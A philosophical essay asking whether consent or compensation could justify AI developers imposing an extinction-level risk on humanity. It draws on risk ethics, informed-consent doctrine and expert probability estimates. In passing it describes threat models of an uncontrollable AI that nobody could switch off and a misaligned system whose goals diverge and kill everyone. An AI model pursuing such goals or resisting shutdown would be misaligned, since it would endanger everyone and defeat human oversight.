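# Consent and compensation tests for imposing extinction-level AI risk

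## What it means to justify a risk to the people who bear it

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, and philosophers, lawyers and economists have long looked for a rule to determine which risks people may impose on each other. Most of their answers require the people exposed to consent to the risk, or whoever creates it to compensate them for their losses. Both requirements are familiar in medicine, traffic and pollution, where most of the people exposed survive whatever happens. It is much less clear how either would apply to a risk that could kill everyone. This question has become practical because some people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe their work carries such a risk.

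In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares releasing an AI model to a taxi driver's gamble. You are in the back seat with your two closest family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström then lists three differences between the driver and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5. The taxi's odds are known, but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The stakes are far larger in Altman's case, both the good the model might do and the eight billion lives it might end. The driver also asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives are at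 stake.

Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. The third plainly does. The second is more doubtful, because the possible benefits also grow with the number of lives. Hardly anyone would risk death to save five minutes, but many people accept a dangerous operation when they stand to gain enough from it. So the taxi case doesn't settle whether the AI risk is worth taking, but it is better evidence about who should decide. The driver would die in the crash too, and his willingness to gamble with his own life gives him no right to gamble with his passengers' lives. The same goes for a developer who would die along with everyone else.

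In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far more capable than any human to pursue the aims people intend. He was worried about future systems and called the risk from existing models low, as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* noted. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post from autumn 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species. He also wrote that private companies, including Anthropic, should never have the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger.

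Estimates from outside the laboratories tend to be lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel of AI experts' estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Extinction is a much worse event, so the experts' estimates for it can't be higher and are presumably a good deal lower.

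These figures are estimates, not measurements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, as saying that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. It also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Critics also suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. But a developer who sincerely believes its work has a 10% chance of killing everyone still has to justify continuing, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

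### Imposing a risk

A risk imposition is an act that raises other people's chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. Hayenhjelm notes in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* that, outside odd cases like Russian roulette, people who impose risks are pursuing some good, and the added chance of harm is a side effect. Whether they may impose the risk depends partly on whether they could get the good in a safer way, or give it up without making some other risk worse.

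An extinction-level risk is a chance that every living human dies from one cause. People worried about such a risk before AI. Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and, according to Häggström, found ignition very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know this when the project detonated the bomb. "Chance" in the definition therefore has to mean chance given the evidence the actor has. Otherwise we would have to say that the test imposed no extinction-level risk on anyone, and that its directors owed nobody an explanation for going ahead.

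### Consent and compensation

A person harmed by a risky project may fairly ask why benefits to others should be a reason for *him* to bear the loss. Subtracting the project's expected harms from its expected benefits does not answer this question. The two usual ways to answer it are consent and compensation.

Each person has a claim that others not injure him. Because the claim is his own, he can waive it, and someone who then acts within the permission does him no wrong. A surgeon, for example, does not wrong a patient by performing an operation the patient has agreed to. If a person has not waived the claim and someone injures him anyway, but afterwards repairs the loss so completely that he is as well off as he would have been, he arguably has no remaining complaint.

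Law contains both routes, and the standard account of them is Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants what you hold must buy it from you at a price you accept, and you may refuse every offer. Under a liability rule, he may take or destroy it without asking as long as he pays a value set by the state, even if you would have demanded more. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a property rule protects Taney's house when a neighbour wants to buy it, and a liability rule protects the same house when the government takes it for public use. If Taney is drunk, the law won't let him sell at all. They call this inalienability, and it shows that a willing buyer and a willing seller are not always enough, which may matter for a bargain in which people put their lives at stake.

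Consent can be actual or hypothetical. Actual consent is permission that a person gives knowing what is at stake and free to refuse. Hypothetical consent is the claim that a person would agree under stated ideal conditions, though nobody has asked them. Philosophers in the social contract tradition derive moral rules from an agreement among all members of society. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* describes the obvious way to extend this approach from harms that are certain to harms that are only possible, which is to require consent from everyone involved. When that means billions of people, hypothetical consent becomes a tempting substitute for actual consent.

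People presume each other's consent in everyday life without trouble. Hayenhjelm gives the example of someone who takes a partner's umbrella on a rainy day, knowing that the partner "would not mind". But the inference becomes less reliable even when we know a person's preferences well. Hayenhjelm imagines a voter who has read up on one of two candidates, has not yet looked at the other, and for the moment prefers the one she knows. Nobody may cast her vote for her because of that preference, since presuming her consent would take away her decision about when she knows enough to choose. Most people alive have probably not yet made up their minds about advanced AI, so this objection will be hard to avoid.

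Compensation also has a standard definition, from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A payment fully compensates someone for another person's act if it leaves him no worse off than he would have been if neither the act nor the payment had happened. That alternative situation is the baseline against which we judge who gains and who loses from a risky act. Nozick used compensation to get around a problem. If everyone has a right that others impose no risk on him, however small, then nobody may do much without asking permission. On Hayenhjelm's reconstruction, Nozick's solution is to let a person impose a risk if he commits beforehand to compensate fully for any harm that results.

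Hayenhjelm doubts that compensation can work as a general justification for imposing risk. If Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle, a new bicycle makes up for the loss but not for the separate wrong of the theft. If compensation were enough, a bully could go on bullying forever as long as he paid in full each time. She thinks a sincere act of repair, one that expresses regret and an intention to stop, can right a wrong afterwards, but nobody can offer that in advance for something they fully intend to do. Payment in advance can tempt people into agreeing, but then the justification depends on their consent. It can also even out the burdens of a project people have already agreed to, as when a society compensates those who live next to a nuclear power plant.

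The philosopher Endörfer gives compensation a larger role in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025). He points out that giving up every useful activity that foreseeably injures someone would require extreme sacrifices, and he sees a duty to compensate the injured as a large part of any workable compromise. Neither he nor Hayenhjelm is writing about extinction. Both think the injured should be compensated, but they disagree about whether a promise to compensate people makes it acceptable to expose them to the risk.

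In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A project meets this standard if the winners fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The Kaldor-Hicks test is weaker because it requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. The two are easy to confuse. Calabresi and Melamed, for example, define economic efficiency by what winners could pay, then remark that people often call this Pareto optimality.

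We can judge a risk ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what finally happens to them. Endörfer illustrates the difference with ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance over a lifetime of being hit by falling debris. Ex ante, each has very little to complain of. But we can expect debris to hit about ten of them, and an ex post judgment gives full weight to their injuries, even though nobody can say yet who they will be.

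### What is different when everyone could die

Unlike the risks from flight paths, surgery or nuclear plants, an extinction-level risk falls on everyone, including the people who would normally act as judges or insurers, or come to help afterwards. A patient can decline an operation and a passenger can get out of a taxi, but nobody can opt out of an extinction-level risk.

The losses also come all at once. In Endörfer's case, debris will almost certainly hit someone, and almost everyone else will be fine. But if eight billion people face a 10% chance of dying from a single shared cause, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, while the actual number will be either eight billion or zero. Air travel will surely kill some people, whose complaints we should hear now. We can't say the same of this risk, because it will most likely have no victims. If it does have victims, no one will survive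 to share their gains with them.

Nozick's condition requires that the victim receive compensation and end up no worse off, but extinction would leave no one to pay or be paid. People must therefore receive any compensation for this risk before the outcome is settled.

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of permanently tripling everyone's consumption, meaning the goods and services they use. The baseline is that the project does not go ahead and people carry on as they are. Both the 10% and the tripling are illustrative, and the tripling is just a large, round gain. The 10% lies between the median and mean estimates from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered a question in that survey about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent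 and severe loss of power, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The example simplifies in ways that both help and hurt the developer's case. It gives everyone the same gain, but Häggström expects even successful AI to wreak havoc in the labour market, which would presumably leave some people worse off. It also leaves out any cures or longer lives that AI might bring, which would strengthen the developer's case.

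Judged ex post, the project is a Pareto improvement if it succeeds and kills everyone if it fails, so neither outcome has both winners and losers. Ex ante, it is a Pareto improvement only if the gamble improves some people's prospects and worsens nobody's. It fails this test if a 10% chance of death outweighs the likely tripling for even one of eight billion people.

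## What actual consent would require

The taxi passengers were in a good position to consent because there were only three of them, they could see the gap in the bridge, and the driver was willing to accept a refusal. An AI developer that wanted actual consent from everyone its work might kill would have to make the risk clear to eight billion people and be willing to accept their refusal.

Medicine has the most developed account of valid consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person must have and understand the relevant information, be competent to decide, and decide voluntarily. She agrees to a particular act "under a certain description", so a patient who has agreed to a cancer examination has not agreed to an experiment. She may refuse even if every doctor thinks she is wrong, and she may leave a research study at any point.

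How strictly these conditions apply depends on the case. Nurses don't explain the remote risks of a blood draw to every patient. Consent has to be more thorough when an intervention is riskier or more controversial, and when the person carrying it out has conflicts of interest and little supervision. Most of these factors apply to a company whose product might kill everyone. But governments change traffic rules without getting each citizen's consent, even though the changes affect how many people die on the roads. Someone who compares AI development to surgery will ask far more of a developer than someone who compares it to traffic policy.

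### What people would have to know

A developer seeking consent would have to tell people how likely a catastrophe is, but experts disagree. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists estimates of more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the subject; 50% from Geoffrey Hinton; and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Amodei's covers anything that goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, including what people and governments might do with AI. Hinton's comes from an interview in which he said he was "kind of 50-50" on whether humanity would find a good way forward. Axios reports a much lower figure from him.

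Lower estimates are common too. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that in a survey of 2,778 researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction, so roughly half or more gave a lower chance. Yudkowsky's figure is about nineteen times the 5% median that researchers gave in 2023, and sceptics like LeCun would give a figure well below that median.

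People can probably give informed consent on the basis of numbers like these if the developer is honest about them. Bioethicists generally accept that a patient can give informed consent to a treatment whose side effects nobody knows yet, as long as the ignorance comes from the early stage of the science and the doctor isn't hiding anything. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, make the same point about nanomaterials, whose health effects are still poorly understood. People who join drug trials also face a great deal of uncertainty, and the remedy is to discuss openly what might go wrong and how little anyone knows about it.

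A drug trial usually starts with small doses and few people, and it can stop when someone falls ill. Nobody can test an extinction risk on a small group first, so people would be consenting to a risk of unknown size. Many who would accept a known 1% risk might reasonably refuse an unknown one.

People would need to know more than the probability. Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what the profession conventionally discloses, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what the particular patient would find pertinent given her own values. The first gives a developer little guidance, because no convention exists for disclosing a risk of human extinction. Under the second, a developer would surely have to mention that some of its own staff put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

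The third requirement is the most demanding. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, includes some speakers who expect AI to protect humanity from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and some who value it as a way for life from Earth to spread into space. Two people could agree about the chance that humans die out but disagree about how bad it would be if machines carried on without them. The probability of extinction alone would not give either of them all the information that mattered to their decision. Dranseika, Piasecki and Waligora (2016) argue in *Relevant Information and Informed Consent in Research* that researchers should try to find out which information matters to the people they ask, which seems sensible here too.

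People may also want to argue about what the technology is for. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, observes that patients rarely question whether curing disease is a good aim, but people often question whether they need a new technology at all. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, complained that the existing masts were more than sufficient and the new ones served only luxury. She concludes that a consent procedure for technology must cover the choices that come before the product, which medical consent can mostly leave out.

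People also have to understand what they are told. Many clinical trial participants misread statistics about risk, overestimate the benefits, or don't realise that they might receive a placebo. Some philosophers think their consent is still valid if the researchers gave them a fair chance to understand. Others think it is valid only if participants at least know that they understand poorly and choose to go ahead anyway. Even the more lenient view would require an AI developer to give every adult on Earth a clear explanation in a language they read.

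### Being free to say no

Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she consents, so a developer who asks permission and abides by the answer does not coerce anyone. Bad alternatives alone do not make consent involuntary either. A patient who will die without an unpleasant drug can voluntarily take it, and someone dying of an incurable disease could voluntarily accept a 10% risk of extinction in the hope of a cure.

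The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a proposal that consent fails when the offer itself unfairly takes options away. A robber's "your money or your life" does this, because before he arrived the victim could keep both. Asking people to accept the risk in return for a share of the proceeds has the same fault if the developer intends to go ahead whatever they answer. They can bear the risk with the money or without it, but they can no longer avoid it, so their agreement shows only that they would rather have the money.

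A refusal has to stop the project, since nobody can escape the risk while it continues. A right to withdraw consent would be even harder to provide. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, notes that nearly all studies on human subjects let participants revoke consent at any time. A person could revoke her consent to an AI project only while somebody could still shut the system down, and the developer would presumably have to ask for consent again before building each more powerful system.

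Some bioethicists think people cannot waive the right to leave a trial, just as they cannot sell themselves into slavery. If they are right, even the sincere consent of all eight billion people might not justify an experiment that nobody can leave. This rule may be too broad, because a patient can validly consent to general anaesthetic even though she can't leave halfway through the operation. But she is helpless for only a few hours, and others can hold the people treating her to account. The rule is most plausible as a protection against falling permanently under someone else's control, and an AI that nobody could switch off would be an extreme case of that.

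### Hansson's argument and the replies

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent would be the wrong model for large engineering projects, even if a developer could meet all these conditions with any one person. He contrasts a doctor, who deals with one known patient at a time, with a company planning a large project, which deals with a group whose members it often cannot precisely identify.

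In medicine, too, consent includes the power to veto, and Hansson thinks it unrealistic to give a veto to every individual whom an engineering project affects. But if the company goes ahead over a few objections, its procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", in Hansson's words as quoted by Häggström, and Hansson denies that such a procedure is informed consent. The company therefore can't realistically obtain informed consent from everyone its project affects.

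The objection Hansson considers most important is that asking for consent gives people a ready-made proposal to accept or reject, when they should take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives.

An extinction-level risk affects everybody, which nearly removes the problem of identifying the group, at least among the living, but makes the problem of vetoes as severe as it can be. Hansson's complaint about ready-made proposals also applies. Someone who can only accept or refuse a new model cannot say that she would prefer a narrower system, or the same system after another ten years of safety research.

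The philosopher Varelius replied in 2008 that collective informed consent is possible without individual vetoes. He thinks vetoes have some uses even in collective decisions, but where they are inappropriate, each person's say should depend on how much she has at stake. Owning something, for instance, does not always entitle a person to veto its use. A landowner may not simply forbid others to use land that means nothing to him if using it is the only way they can survive.

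Varelius's proposal works best when stakes vary a lot, as between a landowner with nothing to lose and neighbours who would die. With extinction, everyone has a life at stake. Under his principle, nobody's interest looks trivial enough to ignore, and it isn't obvious how to rank a healthy twenty-year-old, who could lose sixty years, against a dying man whom AI might save. His scheme would give both of them a substantial say, but neither could refuse the risk for themselves, as a surgical patient can. To that extent, Hansson seems right that consent is no longer what justifies the risk.

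Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, is probably the closest existing comparison, since it too would affect everyone and people could not opt out of some versions. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), Wong accepts that getting explicit consent from everyone is practically impossible, but thinks it is a mistake to conclude immediately that geoengineering must be undemocratic or illegitimate. Explicit consent is only one model, and people tend to favour it because they already favour participatory democracy. Others might infer consent from what people do, or ask what they would agree to under suitable conditions.

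This is a fair warning, but Wong is mainly discussing what makes a decision politically legitimate. He says that even a legitimate project must be morally justified to the individuals it puts at risk, and he mostly sets that question aside. Someone who refuses might accept the authority of the body that overruled her and still want to know what justified risking her life.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, go further than Wong and hold that the need for consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden. They argue this in the context of a worsening climate crisis and slow action on it. An AI developer using the same argument would need to identify a similarly serious emergency that AI would relieve.

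Häggström ends up agreeing with Hansson that the medical notion of informed consent suits large engineering projects badly. But he thinks AI companies would still need collective consent through democratic means before going ahead, and that they don't have it. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, likewise calls it "incredibly impractical" to send everyone in the United States a detailed consent form, but takes it as certain that society does not consent to doomsday.

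### The arithmetic of unanimity

A universal veto is unrealistic. If each person independently has a 99% chance of agreeing to a project, the chance that 1,000 people all agree is 0.99^1,000, or about 4 in 100,000.

Even if only one person in a billion would refuse, we should expect eight refusals among eight billion people, and the chance of none is about 3 in 10,000. For even a 50% chance of unanimity, the refusal rate would have to be below one in 11.5 billion, a number larger than the world's population.

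Real opinions aren't independent. People listen to the same arguments and copy their friends, which can make unanimity more likely than the calculation implies. But the chance that everyone agrees can't be higher than the chance that the most reluctant person agrees. If one person is certain to refuse, that chance is zero. And if one person in a million ticks the wrong box, the developer will receive 8,000 accidental refusals.

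Some people would also refuse in order to be paid. Suppose everyone privately wants a project that would produce a gain worth $8 trillion, or $1,000 a head. Because the project needs every signature, anyone can refuse to sign for less than $8 billion, a thousandth of the total. If 1,001 people do this, their demands exceed the entire gain and the project collapses, even though everyone wanted it. Economists call such people hold-outs. A road builder can sometimes choose a route that avoids a stubborn landowner, but a developer imposing a risk on everyone needs the consent of every hold-out.

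Hold-outs, who refuse in order to bargain, give the same answer as sincere refusers, and the developer has no reliable way to tell them apart. Ignoring hold-outs therefore risks ignoring sincere refusers too. It also isn't obviously wrong to name a high price for something you own, as a property rule lets Taney do with his house. An official who decides which refusals are only bargaining replaces people's consent with the official's own estimate of what their refusals are worth.

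### Whether using AI amounts to consent

ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and some people say this popularity shows that the public consents to what the AI companies are doing. The argument has some merit. Hansson allows that informed consent may work between a company and its individual customers, and Spruit and colleagues mention that buying a product containing nanomaterials may count as a form of consent to their risks. Someone who knows that a product might hurt her, can easily do without it, and buys it anyway has much less to complain about if it does hurt her.

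In 2024, the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel rejected the claim that people consent to AI by using it. She argued that much of the public doesn't know the true costs and benefits of these systems. She also argued that many people use technologies they would rather avoid because they fear falling behind at work, which is why she uses the social network X. And even if using a particular system counts as consent to that system, she argued, it doesn't count as consent to the larger project of building machines that surpass humans in general.

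Better information and less pressure at work could in principle answer her first two points, but not the third, which rests on how consent works everywhere else. According to a Prindle Institute commentary, consent has "a subject, scope and duration". Lending someone your car for an errand doesn't authorise every journey. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot for a shopping list has agreed only to receive that list.

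A person's exposure to an extinction-level risk doesn't depend on whether she uses the product. Suppose she thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing her. Giving up her chatbot would barely change that chance, and she would lose the chatbot's help. Keeping it is therefore almost no evidence of whether she accepts the danger. She also can't withdraw consent by deleting it, because she would remain just as exposed.

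Green similarly notes that the buyer of a self-driving car signs a form, but the pedestrian whom the car might hit never sees one. Using a technology would show, at most, that its users consent, but an extinction-level risk also falls on everyone who has never used it.

A defender could argue more broadly that people have implicitly accepted this technology by accepting others of similar risk. Wong identifies several problems with this inference. It needs an objective way to compare risks, which is hard to find when nobody knows the probabilities. It also assumes that the values people show in the market apply outside it and stay the same over time. Even if these conditions were met, the experts who drew the inference would be deciding for everyone else. Extinction also has hardly any comparable risks. Nuclear weapons are perhaps the nearest case, and almost nobody had a chance to refuse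 those.

### Children and people not yet born

More than two billion people alive today are children, and most of them are not competent to decide about a risk to their lives. In medicine, someone else, usually a parent, decides for them. A parent giving this proxy consent is supposed to decide for the child's good, and in research ethics, parents can generally enrol a child in a study that offers her no benefit only if the risk is small.

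AI might benefit the child a great deal, so risky medical treatment is a better comparison. Parents may agree to an operation with a 10% chance of death if their daughter will otherwise die. It is much harder to justify agreeing to it when she is healthy, in exchange for tripling what she can spend as an adult. A sick child might have more to gain from the cures that AI could bring, but acting on her parents' permission would expose every healthy child to the risk as well.

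Parents also have interests of their own. A father with a fatal illness may stand to gain far more from fast AI progress than his son does, and he would be consenting for both of them. When a decision can wait, doctors often handle such doubts by leaving it until the child is old enough to make it. Much of the disagreement is about whether this decision can wait.

Future people can't consent by proxy in the ordinary sense, because a proxy acts for a particular person and no particular person exists yet. Wong counts this among the reasons explicit consent to geoengineering is impossible. A developer could set aside money for future people, but the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984, makes it unclear what would count as compensation.

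Small changes in people's lives affect who is born. If your parents had conceived a month later than they did, they would have had a different child. A technology that changes where people work and whom they meet will therefore change who is born, and after a few generations perhaps nobody alive would have existed without it.

Suppose an AI project avoids extinction but leaves the world poorer and more dangerous, and a woman born in 2150 complains about it. The project's defenders can reply that she would never have existed without it. If her life is worth living, the project has not made her worse off. Nozick's standard of full compensation does not support her complaint, because it compares how well off she is with how well off she would have been without the project, and without it she would not have existed.

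Some philosophers answer that an act can wrong a person without leaving her worse off overall. This seems right for a child born after a developer takes the gamble and later killed by the AI. She may owe her existence to the project, but she still had a claim not to be exposed to that death. The answer doesn't extend to people whom extinction prevents from being born, because people who never exist can't hold such a claim or waive it.

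It may still be terrible if human history ends and billions of good lives never happen, but that is a judgment about the outcome and does not depend on any individual's permission. A consent test that counts only existing people leaves out what may be the largest loss from extinction, while one that also requires the agreement of future people rules out every project with lasting effects, including those that would make their lives better. Häggström has come to think that arguing from future lives is an impractical detour, because AI threatens to kill people alive today.

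## Whether a consent requirement would forbid almost everything

A developer who cannot get everyone's consent has an obvious reply, which is that a motorist cannot get it either. Nobody asks the pedestrians of a town for permission before driving through it, and hardly anyone thinks drivers should. In steps, the argument is:

1. It is wrong to impose any risk of death on people who have not consented to it.
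2. People who drive, fly planes over houses, vaccinate infants or build power stations impose such risks.
3. These activities are permissible.
4. Therefore the first premise is false.

The argument is valid, and its middle steps are both hard to deny. But the conclusion is only that people may impose some risks without consent, and the risks of AI development might not be among them. To conclude that AI development is permissible, a developer would also have to show that no sensible consent requirement allows driving and forbids AI.

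### Nozick and the problem of paralysis

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how small a chance of harming someone could still violate that person's rights. A research summary from Stockholm University credits him as the first to discuss risk in the theory of moral rights. He considered multiplying the harm by its probability and calling the act a violation if the result reaches some fixed value. The natural value to choose is the smallest harm that violates a right when the harm is certain. But people who believe in natural rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates one, so the value can't be higher than a penny.

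If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone amounts to a penny of expected harm. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, puts the chance of killing a neighbour by starting a fire while making toast in the order of one in billions. So on this rule, making toast comes close to violating the neighbour's rights.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, thinks a right against every risk of harm "would make human society impossible". Letting people waive the right doesn't help much. You could stop your neighbour from driving, and she could stop you from heating your house with coal because she breathes the smoke. Hansson calls the result a "society of stalemates", and philosophers often call this difficulty the problem of paralysis.

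Nozick suspected that the difficulty came partly from framing the question in terms of probability. Probability is continuous from zero to one, so any threshold will look arbitrary. He thought a better theory might start from some other feature of risky acts, though he knew of no satisfactory one. By the same reasoning, a narrower consent rule that separates AI from driving is principled if it rests on a relevant difference between them, rather than on a number chosen to get the desired answer.

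Nozick also explained that we sometimes let people act without asking because it may be impossible, or ruinously expensive, to find out who the victim will be or to reach him in time. He added that the victim's refusal doesn't count as such an obstacle. The driver qualifies because she has no idea which pedestrian she might hit, whereas an AI developer knows who would die. The developer still has part of the driver's excuse, since asking eight billion people would be very expensive, but that excuse doesn't cover people who have already said no.

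### The street crossing and the immortality machine

Driving kills people one at a time, but even a rule that required the world's consent only for acts that might kill everyone would forbid crossing the street if it covered every non-zero chance of catastrophe. Häggström says that whenever he crosses a street, there is some chance that he sets off a chain of events ending in global catastrophe, and he puts the probability above 10^-30. Wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped start the First World War.

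One reply is that a pedestrian has no reason to think he is more likely to start a war by crossing the street than by staying where he is, so on the evidence he has, he isn't imposing a risk of catastrophe on anyone. Perhaps crossing does add a tiny risk, because busier lives may produce slightly more accidents of every kind. But even if all eight billion people crossed ten streets a day for eighty years, each time with a 10^-30 chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be about two in a thousand trillion. Any workable rule has to exempt risks that small, and it can do so without exempting a 10% risk.

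A second case comes from an online argument about whether AI might save more people than it kills. One commenter imagined a machine with a 49% chance of killing you and a 51% chance of making you immortal. He wrote that anyone who pointed it at you without permission would be committing a terrible crime, and that you could defend yourself by force. He thought the heads of AI companies were doing the same thing to everybody. The reply was that vaccines occasionally kill, and that doctors give them to children who cannot meaningfully consent.

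Both commenters have a point. Using the machine on someone who hasn't agreed seems outrageous despite the enormous expected gain in years of life, so a good expected outcome doesn't make asking unnecessary. Infant vaccination shows that the person at risk doesn't always have to consent. But the infant hasn't refused, her parents decide for her, and the vaccine protects her from a disease that is more dangerous than the vaccine. The machine's victim is an adult who could answer if asked. Vaccination is therefore a poor precedent for overruling people who can speak for themselves, though it is a good one for treating people who can't.

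### Five narrower rules

Each rule below drops the consent requirement for some class of risks. The example is still the project with a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of tripling everyone's consumption.

| Consent is unnecessary if... | Driving | Vaccination | Nuclear power | Running example | What the verdict on AI depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the risk to each person is tiny | Allowed, trip by trip | Allowed | Allowed | Needs consent | Whether the chance of extinction is above the cut-off |
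| people impose the risk on each other | Allowed among drivers | Roughly allowed | Doubtful for neighbours of the plant | Needs consent | Who creates the risk, more than its size |
| someone can repair the harm | Allowed for dents, not deaths | Not for deaths | Not for deaths | Needs consent | Any chance of extinction above zero |
| the harm is below a certain size | Allowed | Allowed | Needs consent or another strong reason | Needs consent or another strong reason | Whether extinction is a realistic possibility |
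| the good sufficiently outweighs the risk | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the alternatives | Depends on the benefits | The probability itself |

### Exempting tiny risks

Firing a revolver with one bullet in its ten chambers at a stranger's head carries a 10% risk of killing them, and nobody may do it. A car journey or a dose of vaccine carries a risk thousands of times smaller. People can disagree about whether consent should become necessary at a risk of one in ten thousand or one in a million and still agree that it is necessary at 10%. The exact cut-off is partly a matter of choice, but that matters only for risks near it.

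Probability alone can't determine which risks are permissible, though. Smith imagines a rule that permits any risk of death below one in 500,000, and a man who picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in it. He spins the cylinder, aims at somebody's head and pulls the trigger. With six chambers in each gun, the chance of death is one in 600,000, so the rule allows it, yet a bystander would surely be justified in using force to stop him.

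McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, suggests that the difference lies in what people intend. A Sunday driver can impose a one-in-a-million risk on Jones, who lives by the road, and so can someone who plays roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun, but only the roulette player intends the risk, while the driver merely foresees it. Smith responds with the example of a man whose toaster is broken. A third party offers him toast if he will play a round of low-risk roulette on his neighbour. The man only wants the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but Smith thinks agreeing would be hardly any better than playing for fun. If Smith is right, AI developers can't do much to justify the danger by pointing out that it is an unwanted side effect.

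Smith proposes asking whether the harm would need special explanation. If a neighbour dies because you made toast, there must be some further explanation, such as bad wiring or a gas leak. If he dies because you played Russian roulette on him, nothing further needs explaining, however small the chance was. Smith thinks we have a right against risks of the second kind. He isn't writing about AI, but his test offers the kind of principled distinction Nozick was looking for, and driving, vaccination and nuclear power mostly pass it.

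The test is harder to apply to AI. Häggström thinks that a sufficiently capable system may well develop goals very different from ours unless its makers prevent it. On that view, if developers release such a system without knowing how to align it and it kills everyone, the catastrophe needs little explaining. A sceptic like LeCun would presumably say that such a catastrophe would take a string of surprising failures. So the test replaces a dispute about probability with a dispute about how these systems work, which may be easier to investigate. A harm could be quite probable and still need explaining, so Smith leaves room for a right against high probabilities as well.

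A cut-off for each person's risk also doesn't account for how many people are exposed. In a case Smith takes from McCarthy, a man can dump poison in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the cut-off lies between those two risks, he should choose the river. But if the million risks are independent, the chance that he harms somebody is about 63%. The problem also arises when the risks have a shared cause. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, but each person's risk is the same as Jones's on a Sunday morning.

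The rule also needs to specify what counts as one act. Häggström mentions that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If companies applied that limit separately to each new model, 35 releases at the limit would make extinction more likely than not.

### Exempting risks people impose on each other

Drivers endanger one another, and most would rather accept this than give up driving. Nozick credits the legal scholar Charles Fried with the idea that people would agree to a pool of "normal" risks. Each person gains the right to endanger others while pursuing his own ends, and grants them the same right. Vaccination fits this idea reasonably well, since each vaccinated child bears a small risk and helps to protect the others.

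The risk from an AI company is much less reciprocal than the risk from driving. A few thousand people create it and eight billion bear it, and almost none of the eight billion could impose a comparable risk in return. Giving everyone the same right would not help. Driving remains tolerable when millions of people do it, but if a thousand developers each took an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive with a probability of only 37%. People can recognize this difference without agreeing on an estimate of AI risk.

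But the rule forbids too much else. Nozick notes that children who die from other people's risks never get to use their side of the bargain. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adds that pedestrians and cyclists who never drive are also outside the pool. So are people who live under flight paths and never fly. Hansson would widen the pool so that people can exchange different kinds of risk, which changes the question to whether the whole exchange is fair.

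Steigleder instead thinks driving is permissible because drivers can control the danger. A driver who pays attention and follows the rules can be confident enough that she won't kill a pedestrian who also follows them. If she drives carelessly, she loses the permission. Developers could claim the same permission for systems they know how to control. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that developers couldn't claim it for superintelligence.

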